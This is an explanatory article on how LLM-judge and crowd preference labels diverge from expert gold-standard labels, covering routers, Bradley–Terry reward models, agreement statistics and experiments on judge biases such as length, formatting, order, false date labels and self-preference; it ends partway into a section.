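# How preference labels from LLM judges and crowds differ from gold-standard quality, and how the bias is corrected

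## The two kinds of label and why they are mixed

Developers of large language models often need to know which of two responses to a query is better, so that they can compare and train models. If the query has a verifiable answer, as an arithmetic problem does, a program can check the responses. Most questions people ask chatbots have no such answer, so a person or another model has to judge.

The resulting labels fall into two kinds. A gold-standard label is an assessment that the developer treats as authoritative for the task: a domain expert's rating, a score on a rubric written by experts, or a check against a verified correct answer. A preference label is a judgment of which of two responses is better, made by a member of the public (a crowd rater) or a language model prompted to compare responses (an LLM judge). Gold-standard labels are scarce because they are expensive. Preference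 labels are cheap and plentiful, but they can differ systematically from the gold standard, and by more on some queries than on others. Many developers train on both kinds, so these differences affect the models they train.

### Collecting a label

The same invented example illustrates each way of collecting labels. A patient writes that they take the blood thinner warfarin and have had a headache since the morning. They ask whether they can take ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. An expensive model returns a long answer with headings. It advises against ibuprofen, asks about any recent blow to the head, suggests paracetamol without giving a daily limit, and adds paragraphs on sleep and drinking water. A cheap model answers in four sentences. It advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol with a daily limit, but doesn't ask about a blow to the head.

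To get a verdict from an LLM judge, the developer puts the query and both answers into a prompt and asks which answer is better, usually allowing a tie. To guard against judges that favour whichever answer comes first, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the judge twice with the answers in swapped order and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. In a medical version of such a prompt, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Router*, a paper on training with mixed labels, told the judge to act as a medical expert, listed considerations such as accuracy, safety and tone, and asked for a single number, either 1, −1 or 0.

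The best-known source of crowd verdicts is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that the left answer is better, the right one is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on named models do not count towards the ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they ask for a pairwise comparison rather than an absolute score because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading rubric. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the vote with a simple model in which the voter perceives some quality in each answer and has a threshold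 of acceptability. The voter rejects both answers if they fall below the threshold, and otherwise prefers the better one.

On this platform, the person who asks the question also votes on the answers. The warfarin patient would be voting on advice about something they did not know, so they seem poorly placed to notice a missing dose limit. This will not be true of every voter, since LMArena says its users include subject-matter experts, who vote on their own prompts.

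Experts with a rubric, by contrast, first write down what a good answer must contain and how many points each item earns. For the warfarin query, they might give five points for advising against ibuprofen, three for asking about a blow to the head, and two for suggesting paracetamol with a daily limit. A grader then scores each answer separately. Under the all-or-nothing rule in Zhang and colleagues' grading prompt, the long answer earns 8 of 10 points and the short one 7. Experts can also compare answers in pairs, as they did for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work. A label is therefore gold-standard because of the authority the developer grants its source, not because of its format.

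The costs differ mainly because of whose time each label takes, and how much of it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $416 for human labels on 5,000 social-media comments, or about 8 cents each, against about a tenth of a cent per label from the language model GPT-5.2. Sorting a short comment takes less work than comparing two long answers, so the ratio is more informative than the prices, though it also varies. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.0025 per example for a model on one's own hardware but about $0.36 for a top commercial model, close to the £0.41 per example for labels from three crowd workers. Discarded answers can also raise the price of crowd labels. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the price of 100 examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33 because the researchers had to pay every crowd worker but kept only some of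 the answers. Arena doesn't pay its voters, and its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes in *$100M in eight months*.

Expert labels cost far more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments, work that the paper values at $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgment. Each GDPval comparison took more than an hour on average. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an expert oncologist's time at up to $500 an hour, so an hour-long comparison at that rate would cost as much as half a million of the cheapest machine labels. Rubrics also take work to write. PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions that Zhang and colleagues used, needed 182 professionals to write 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks, about 18 per task.

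### Quality gain, and the shift between two evaluations

To combine the labels, developers must first express them all as a quality gain, which is how much better the first of two responses is than the second under a stated way of evaluating. Here, the first response is the expensive model's. Zhang and colleagues code a preference verdict as 1 if the first response wins, −1 if the second wins, and 0 for a tie. This coding has no separate value for "both are bad", so developers must either count those verdicts as 0 or drop them. Under a rubric, the gain is the difference between the two scores, here 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. For a query with a verified answer, the gain is 1 if only the first response is correct, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both or neither are.

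Any single label is partly accidental, since another voter might have pressed another button and another grader might have read a criterion more strictly. The useful quantities are therefore the expected gains for a given query q. ψ(q) is the expected quality gain under gold-standard evaluation and η(q) the expected quality gain under preference evaluation. A gold-standard label r and a preference label y are then

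r = ψ(q) + ε and y = η(q) + ε′,

where the errors ε and ε′ average zero for each query. Suppose that ψ is 0.1 for the warfarin query. Suppose also that 70% of voters would choose the long answer, 20% would call a tie and 10% would choose the short one. Then η is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. An LLM judge would have an η of its own, perhaps close to 1 if it picked the long answer on nearly every run.

The shift function is the difference between the two expectations:

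Δ(q) = ψ(q) − η(q).

Δ is the amount a developer must add to a preference label to match the gold standard on average. For the warfarin query, Δ is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, and the minus sign means voters overrate the expensive model's advantage. When a query asks to convert half a milligram into micrograms and both models give the same correct figure, votes and rubric may well agree, and Δ would be about zero. Zhang and colleagues interpret Δ as the causal effect of evaluating a query by the gold standard instead of by preference.

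Part of any measured Δ can come from a difference in units. A rubric difference of 0.1 and a vote of 1 are on different scales, so Zhang and colleagues multiply the gold-standard gains by a constant to match their variance to that of the preference labels. A different constant would give a different Δ. In the example, the two scales already agree.

Δ also depends on what the developer has chosen as gold, which need not be the truth. Zhang and colleagues leave the choice to the system's operator, who may use correct answers, rubric scores or even the output of an internal scoring model. In their own experiments, the language model GPT-5-mini did the grading, using rubrics written by experts. Zheng and colleagues, who wanted to predict which chatbot people like, treated human preference itself as the gold standard, and LMArena's *Series A* announcement uses the same term for the platform's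 votes as a measure of real-world performance. A vote is direct evidence of what users like but only indirect evidence of whether medical advice is sound, so it can be a gold-standard label for one purpose and a biased one for another. Experts also disagree among themselves, and Chiang and colleagues note that a definitive ground truth may be unattainable for some complex tasks.

### What routers and reward models learn

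A router is a program that chooses which language model answers a query, weighing quality against cost. Zhang and colleagues study a router that chooses between one expensive and one cheap model. With the difference in cost set to one unit, the best rule is to use the expensive model if ψ(q) > w. The cost weight w is the quality gain the operator requires to justify the extra cost. To set w, the operator can try several values on queries with gold-standard labels and take the smallest one that stays within the budget.

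With w = 0.3, the warfarin query should go to the cheap model, because ψ is only 0.1. A router that had learned η instead would compare 0.6 with 0.3 and send the query to the expensive model. Routers of the second kind are in use. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), RouteLLM estimates the probability that a person would prefer the strong model's answer and calls the strong model when that probability exceeds a threshold. Arena also runs a router, which its *Introducing Max* credits to more than five million votes, but this router is designed to select the most capable model for each prompt rather than the cheapest adequate one.

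Such systems commonly turn verdicts into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each competitor a score s and makes the probability that A beats B the logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. Arena's leaderboard has one score per language model, but in a router the scores can also depend on the query, as in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing* (2025).

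A reward model applies the same formula to single responses. It learns from preference labels to score a response to a given prompt. Developers then train other models by scoring their responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that direct preference optimization also relies on the Bradley–Terry model, but trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In the warfarin example, the long answer wins seven of every eight votes that are not ties, which corresponds to a lead of ln 7, or about 1.95 points, but it is barely ahead on the rubric. If the reward model attributes that lead to length and headings, the model being trained will learn to write longer responses with more headings.

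Frauen and colleagues add that the Bradley–Terry model can be wrong, since preferences may be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can represent. This problem is separate from the shift, because even a Bradley–Terry model that fitted the votes perfectly would recover what voters prefer, and Δ would be just as large.

### Why more labels do not help, and why pooling fails

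Noise is the error that averages out over many labels of the same kind, and bias is the error that remains. With the vote shares above, a single vote on the warfarin query has a standard deviation of about 0.66. The average of 10 votes typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.21, that of 1,000 votes by 0.02, and that of 100,000 votes by 0.002. The developer ends up with a very precise estimate of 0.6, but the quantity they wanted is 0.1. Frauen and colleagues similarly point out that when a judge favours long responses, judging more examples without unbiased reference labels only makes the biased estimate more precise. Gold-standard labels can be noisy too, but if their errors average zero, collecting more of them brings the estimate closer to the correct value. Suppose a physician's assessments scatter around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A single assessment would then have an expected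 squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the average of an unlimited number of votes.

The obvious way to use both kinds of label is to pool them and fit one regression, ignoring where each label came from. One experiment by Zhang and colleagues has the proportions that make this go wrong. Out of 5,000 medical queries they set aside 500 for testing and gave 100 a gold-standard label, which left 4,400 with a preference label. A least-squares regression aims at the average label for each kind of query. If queries like the warfarin one are equally likely to land in either group, that average is

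(100 × 0.1 + 4,400 × 0.6) / 4,500 ≈ 0.589.

The gold-standard labels move the estimate from 0.6 to 0.589, and the router still sends the query to the expensive model. In general, pooling estimates η(q) + p(q)Δ(q), where p(q) is the share of gold-standard labels among queries like q, here about 2%. Collecting more preference labels shrinks that share and makes the estimate worse. To bring the estimate below the threshold of 0.3, the developer would need more than 6,600 gold-standard labels alongside the 4,400 votes. Giving each of the 100 existing gold-standard labels more than 66 times the weight of a vote would have the same effect on the average, but the result would then depend heavily on the noise in those 100 labels.

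The developer could make better use of the votes by correcting them for the shift. If they knew Δ(q), they could add it to every preference label y. The expectation of y + Δ(q) would then be ψ(q), so all 4,400 votes would count towards the gold-standard target. In practice they have to estimate Δ from their few gold-standard labels, and a single average correction may not be enough. Subtracting 0.5 from every vote would correct the warfarin query but introduce an error of 0.5 on the milligram conversion, where the votes and rubric had agreed.

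## Comparisons of judges and crowds with experts on the same items

To estimate Δ, a developer needs both a gold-standard label and a preference label for the same responses. Researchers have collected such pairs in law, finance, health and several other fields. They mostly report how often the two labels agree rather than how far they differ on average. A judge can agree with experts on most items and still overrate one model.

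The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose the responses in a test meet 90% of the criteria in a rubric. A grader that marks every criterion as met, without reading anything, will agree with the expert 90% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

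κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters used each label as often as they do now but ignored the items. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. For the careless grader, p_o and p_e are both 0.9, so κ is 0.

Macro F1 is another way to handle the same problem. The F1 score for a single label, such as "met", is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the grader's "met" marks that the expert also gave, and the share of the expert's "met" marks that the grader also gave. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The careless grader gets 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", for a macro F1 of 0.47.

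### Judges that apply an expert's rubric

The highest agreement comes from judges that grade with a rubric. In PRBench, the benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults. Each criterion had to cover a single point, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information needed to grade it. The grader therefore only has to check whether a response contains what the criterion describes, since the experts have already decided how much it matters.

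To choose a grader for *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had two experts and three language models mark every criterion for responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 of the benchmark's tasks. If those tasks had the benchmark's average number of criteria, each rater made roughly 3,500 marks.

| Grader | Average κ with experts | Average macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
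| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini, which was cheaper. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, also uses a language model to grade with this kind of rubric, and its developers compared the model's grades with those of experts. Akyürek and colleagues report higher macro F1 scores than HealthBench's, both between model and expert and between experts.

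These figures are for agreement on single criteria, and agreement on which response is better can be much lower. In the warfarin example, the long answer scores 8 points across three criteria and the short one scores 7. Suppose a grader has a 90% chance of getting each of the six marks right, independently of the others. The grader will rank the long answer first only about 75% of the time, rank the short one first 22% of the time, and otherwise report a tie. On average, the measured gain will be 0.08 instead of 0.1, because random marking errors bring the two scores closer together.

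*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tests an LLM judge on whole answers to law exam questions. The questions come from the University of Zurich, along with the professors' model answers. Three legal experts independently scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. The average correlation between experts was 0.70, and their scores differed by 1.95 points on average. Their weighted κ, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.49. For the LLM judge, GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 each scored the answers against the professor's model answer, and Fan and colleagues used the lowest of the three scores.

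They then applied the Alternative Annotator Test, which checks whether a model can replace a human rater. The test leaves out one expert at a time and measures how often the judge comes closer than that expert to the average of the other two. The judge came closer than the three experts on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, respectively, so it passed against all three.

A biased judge can pass this test, because a single expert's score is noisy and easy to beat. Suppose the experts' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a spread that matches the average difference of 1.95 points. A judge with no errors would then come closer than the third expert about 70% of the time. A judge that scored every answer 0.9 points too high would come closer about 60% of the time, and 50 answers are too few to tell these two judges apart reliably.

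A uniform error of this kind would not harm a router, because it cancels in the difference between two scores, but leniency towards one model's answers would not cancel. Fan and colleagues took the lowest score partly to limit the advantage a judge may give to answers from its own model family. They also found that some judges were more lenient than others, with GPT-4o the most lenient of the four, and that judges' scores were further from the human scores on answers where the experts disagreed more.

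### Judges asked only which answer is better

Agreement is lower when the judge is not given criteria for a good answer. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 dietetics questions and 25 mental health questions like those a client might ask. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two answers to questions in their own field, and an LLM judge compared the same answers. On overall preference, the judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%.

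With two possible verdicts, random guessing would produce agreement about 50% of the time. If both raters choose each answer half the time, the two rates correspond to κ of 0.36 and 0.28, compared with about 0.60 for the better graders in PRBench. Part of the shortfall may come from the task, since people also often disagree about which of two answers is better. For more general questions, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement between human raters of 66% and 63% in two earlier studies. The judges that Szymanski and colleagues tested are also two years old, and newer models may do better.

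The two studies differ in field, model and type of item, so the contrast is only suggestive. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the study of German TikTok comments, includes a more controlled comparison, in which GPT-5.2 labeled the same 25,974 comments under two prompts. One prompt asked whether the comment was anti-immigrant. The other asked first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of comments with the single question and 21.8% with the two narrower ones. Its agreement with the crowd workers, averaged over topics, rose from 74% to 79%.

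The crowd workers had also agreed poorly on a single question. Their κ (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.175 in an early pilot, so the researchers split the question in two. A closely related measure of agreement was then between 0.43 and 0.49. For GPT-5.2, however, the wording changed along with the number of questions. The single-question prompt counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, so some of GPT-5.2's improvement may come from a better definition.

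Language models can fall short of expert labels even when they are given the experts' written instructions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the full annotation guidelines for five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine that experts had labelled by consensus. On 200 items from each dataset, the average accuracy of four models that answered directly ranged from 64% to 69%. In law, accuracy was 84–87% on one dataset and 43–47% on another. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and they labelled text rather than judging answers, so their accuracy levels are weak evidence about current judges. The spread within law is more informative, because it means that an agreement rate from one legal task is a poor guide to the rate on another.

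Tseng and colleagues also let three models discuss their labels. After two rounds, the models agreed almost perfectly and their accuracy had improved. But they still sometimes settled on a wrong label when one of them had proposed the correct one at the start, so unanimous agreement among judges doesn't guarantee that a label is correct.

### Why an agreement rate does not measure bias

Suppose experts compare a long and a short answer to each of 100 queries, and prefer the long answer on 50 and the short one on 50. Two judges each agree with the experts on 80 queries. Judge A errs at random, so it wrongly picks the short answer on 10 queries and the long answer on 10. Judge B errs only in favour of length, so it wrongly picks the long answer on 20.

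| | Experts | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins for the long answer | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Wins for the short answer | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Agreement with experts | – | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's κ | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Macro F1 | – | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Average quality gain of the long answer | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average Δ | – | 0 | −0.4 |

The judges score almost the same on all three agreement measures. But a developer who relied on judge B would conclude that the model with the long answers wins 70% of the time, although the experts see no difference between the models.

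The judges also differ in whether repeated questioning helps. If judge A has a 20% chance of error each time, its average verdict over many attempts will be 0.6 where the experts' verdict is 1, and −0.6 where theirs is −1. These averages are closer to zero than the experts' verdicts but have the same sign, so a developer who asks often enough can recover the experts' choices. Judge B picks the long answer every time on the 20 queries it gets wrong, so Δ is −2 on those queries and 0 on the other 80, however many times the developer asks.

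Judge B's κ and macro F1 happen to be very close to those of o4-mini in PRBench. The published agreement figures are not enough to determine whether o4-mini is biased, because Akyürek and colleagues pooled the marks for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before calculating agreement. A grader that was too generous to one model and too strict with the other could have obtained the same scores. Checking for this bias would require counting the errors separately for each model and in each direction, which can be done with the existing labels.

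### A crowd and a language model against the same expert

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a domain expert relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the majority of the crowd workers on 88.3% of comments (κ = 0.73) and with the language model Qwen3.5 on 75.8% (κ of about 0.51, calculated from the reported counts).

The crowd's errors were nearly balanced. The crowd flagged 38 comments as anti-immigrant and the expert flagged 36, so their 14 disagreements must be 8 comments that only the crowd flagged and 6 that only the expert flagged. Qwen3.5 flagged 59 comments and disagreed with the expert on 29, 26 of them comments that only Qwen3.5 flagged. Measured against the expert's labels, it was wrong on 31% of the comments the expert did not flag but on only 8% of those the expert flagged.

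The expert's notes suggest two reasons. On short or ambiguous comments, Qwen3.5 inferred a reference to immigrants that the expert could not find in the text. It also tended to treat criticism of immigration policy as hostility towards immigrants. Both would probably recur if the model labelled the same comments again, so they are sources of bias rather than noise.

GPT-5.2 was less biased overall, but its errors depended heavily on the topic. With the two-question prompt, it flagged comments about welfare and economic competition at a rate only 0.7 percentage points higher than the crowd's. Its rate was 49 points higher on comments about border control, so a single average correction would not suit either topic.

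Majority voting raised the crowd's agreement with the expert from 84.6%, the average share of workers on a comment who agreed with the expert, to 88.3%. The majority label matched the expert's on 96.3% of the comments where workers were unanimous but on only 71.8% of those where they were split, so a split vote is a useful sign that a comment needs an expert.

These results come from one expert and 120 comments, and they do not show that crowds are generally less biased than LLM judges. The workers, proficient German speakers who had passed a qualification test, answered two precise questions about a short text. A visitor to Arena compares two long answers and may know as little about the subject as the warfarin patient. Szymanski and colleagues argue that an ordinary user may not notice inaccurate advice or recognise the importance of a dietary restriction.

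### When experts disagree with one another

All these comparisons treat the expert as the standard. But experts also make mistakes and disagree with each other, so part of the gap between a judge and an expert comes from the expert.

A simple calculation shows how large this part can be. Suppose two experts agree on 80% of yes-or-no items, and their errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. Each expert is then wrong on about 11% of items. A judge that was never wrong would agree with either expert only about 89% of the time. A judge that agreed with each expert 80% of the time would be as accurate as they are, wrong on about 11% of items rather than 20%.

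The same reasoning applies to PRBench, where κ between the experts was 0.589. If the two labels were equally common, a perfect grader would reach a κ of about 0.77 with each expert. The 0.603 that o4-mini achieved would then make it about as accurate as an expert, with room to improve.

Some researchers question whether there is a single correct label. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. They argue that disagreement between experts often reflects real differences in professional judgment rather than noise, and that even one expert's standards can change over time. When they asked a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict each expert's scores without examples, it was exactly right 34% of the time for one expert and 2% for another. These figures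 measure how closely the model matches each expert, not how closely the experts match one another, but they show that a judge's measured quality can depend heavily on which expert the developer hires.

Lin and colleagues also tried to make the model more like each expert by editing it with information about that expert. Adding the expert's own scoring criteria to a description of their background made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts. This may be because experts rely on knowledge they cannot easily put into words. The criteria may also have been partly a rationalisation, because the experts wrote them after scoring. Either explanation is a problem for rubrics, which can only include what experts write down.

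In PRBench, independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. They were reviewing finished criteria that a second expert had already edited, and it is easier to approve a colleague's criterion than to come up with the same one independently. The figure therefore does not measure how similar two separately written rubrics would be.

Feng and colleagues found that human evaluators can also be inconsistent with themselves. On difficult comparisons, evaluators gave contradictory verdicts on about a third of the pairs when the answers swapped places. Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels may not be a reliable gold standard. They propose assessing judges by consistency instead, testing whether a judge's verdict stays the same when the answers swap places and whether its verdicts on six answers form a coherent ranking.

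Across 13 language models, consistency on these tests correlated strongly with accuracy on two benchmarks with known answers, so the tests can help identify unreliable judges. However, they cannot detect a stable bias. A judge that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score, because it would give the same verdict in either order and would rank any six answers of different lengths coherently.

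Disagreement between experts is also a poor explanation for errors that mostly go one way. Expert errors that average zero for each query lower the agreement rate but do not change the average difference between expert and judge. Random mistakes by the TikTok expert could explain some of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, but are unlikely to explain why 26 of them went in the same direction. This expert may still have had an unusually narrow idea of hostility. Testing that would require labels from a second expert rather than more labels from the same one.

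Whether expert disagreement counts as noise or as bias depends on what the developer wants to measure. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026), a checklist for people who use LLM judges, recommends defining the concept first, then choosing criteria for it and stating whose values those criteria reflect. It adds that agreement with a reference score covers only one aspect of a judge's validity.

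In the warfarin example, a developer could define ψ as the average score that a stated group of physicians would give. Differences between physicians chosen at random from that group would then be noise, which the developer could reduce by asking more of them. If the developer instead defined ψ by one hospital's guideline, a physician who followed different rules would be a biased source of labels.

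An average is less useful when groups of experts hold different standards. If half the physicians consider the question about a blow to the head essential and the other half consider it unnecessary, their average score matches neither view. The developer could choose one of the standards or estimate a separate ψ for each. Either way, the developer needs to define the target towards which the judge or crowd labels are corrected.

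## Experiments that change one feature of a response or prompt

Comparisons with experts show how often a judge or crowd is wrong, but rarely why. To look for a cause, researchers change one feature of a pair of answers that should not matter, such as their order or stated author, and ask for the verdict again. If the quality of the answers stays the same, a consistent change in the verdicts must come from that feature.

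These experiments estimate a feature's effect on a label by comparing two versions of an item under one evaluation method, whereas Δ compares two evaluation methods on the same item. Suppose a researcher removes the headings from the long warfarin answer, and the voters' expected gain η falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The rubric gives no points for headings, so ψ stays at 0.1 and Δ moves from −0.5 to −0.3. The headings' effect on the votes explains 0.2 of the original gap, but the researcher needs the rubric scores to know that a gap of 0.3 remains.

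### Rewriting answers to favour the worse one

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench to test for 12 suspected biases. For each bias, they drew 500 answer pairs from a collection in which people had marked the better answer. For seven of the biases, including length, attractive formatting and assertive tone, they had a language model rewrite both answers to strengthen the feature in the worse one and weaken it in the better one. For gender and race, they added a statement of identity to the better answer. For the other three, they left the answers unchanged but put the worse answer first, told the judge that most people preferred the worse answer, or inserted a remark between the answers that made the second look like a correction of the first.

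The researchers tested 11 judges that write out a verdict and seven reward models. They mainly measured the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. The table gives this share for six of the judges, along with the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. Reward models score each answer separately, so the last three tests do not apply to them.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Order | All biases | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
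|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Prometheus-7B, trained as a judge | 51.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama), a reward model | 15.5% | 20.4% | – | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |

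The percentages overstate the bias because they also include noise. A judge that flipped a coin would turn half of its correct verdicts into wrong ones without favouring any feature. The difference between the last two columns is more informative. It is 93 verdicts out of 4,504 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 2 percentage points of accuracy, and 969 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, or 21.5 points. For the Skywork model it is 45 out of 3,004, which could be chance (p = 0.056), although an average over nine features can hide a large effect from one of them.

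Accuracy on the original pairs predicts these effects poorly. Two of the reward models were each right on 83% of the original pairs, but one lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other 23%. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

The design also assumes that the better answer is still better after rewriting. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs and kept only those where it agreed with the original human choice. This left 291 of the 500 length pairs. The rewriting may have made many of the better answers worse, for example by cutting useful content to shorten them. Gemini may also have favored the longer answers because of their length, in which case the check removed the most misleading pairs and the reported rates are too low. Or Gemini may have disagreed with the human choice even before the rewriting.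 The number of discarded pairs is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### False labels on an unchanged answer

Some experiments leave the answers unchanged and add a false statement about where they came from. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this with 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They told the judge that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the dates. On the questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points. On the stories, GPT-4o shifted by 16 points and Gemini by 4.

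GPT-4o also favoured an answer from a "human expert" over one from an unknown source by 18 points. The full reported ranking is experts first, then humans, language models and unknown sources. Several steps in that ranking rest on shifts of 3 to 7 points across 100 pairs, which is weak evidence.

*The Judge Who Never Admits*, the follow-up study by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), used six judges and more kinds of label. On the stories, the effect of the date ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. Calling one author educated and the other uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points. Gender labels never shifted them by more than 6 points, and the direction varied.

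The judges' written reasons are little help in finding these effects. None of the reasons in the 2025 study mentioned a label. In the 2026 study, Gemma-3-27B cited the date in 46% of its reasons on the questions, and its choices still shifted by 37 points. Qwen3-235B cited it in 57%, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. On the stories, no judge cited the date in more than 5% of its reasons.

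Some of this may not be bias. Medical advice from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge has some reason to mark down an answer labelled with that year, even if the label is false. That reasoning is weaker for short stories, because the date of a story is little evidence of its quality.

A larger experiment found that unfavourable cues shift scores more than favourable ones. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, with favourable and unfavourable versions of seven cues. Four of the cues were added statements that left the answer unchanged. The unfavourable versions lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for the other judges. The favourable versions raised it by at most 0.24, excluding two cues that had the opposite effect. Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by 1.56 points when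 a note said that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, but also by about 0.46 when the note said that 92% had found it helpful. A developer therefore cannot infer even the direction of an effect from whether the cue is favourable.

### A judge's own work

Many studies have reported that LLM judges favour their own answers, which is known as self-preference. The finding is hard to interpret because a strong model's answers may be better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of self-preference, answer quality and being told who wrote the answer.

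Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a set of 200 prewritten ones. The models wrote no prose, so a judge could not recognise a selection by its writing style. Each model then scored all 300 selections on four seven-point scales without knowing who had made them. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others, and Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher. Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points lower.

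Nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly, which suggests they were good. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that controlled for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored. The average self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges, and 0.003 without two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. An alternative analysis kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them. The average effect was not significant, but the judges differed widely, so any particular judge may still favor its own selections.

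For the second experiment, the researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with one from another model that the judge had scored about equally. They then told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. The true author made a difference of only 0.02 points. All ten judges showed this gap between labels, but it arose in different ways. Compared with their blind scores, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

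The effect was smaller on research proposals, which the judges scored from 1 to 10. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Developers can avoid the label effect by not telling the judge who wrote an answer. However, a judge may still favour its own prose if it recognises the style. The blind experiment used lists of story elements, which cannot test for this, so its result is less reassuring for ordinary use.

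### Examples in the judge's prompt

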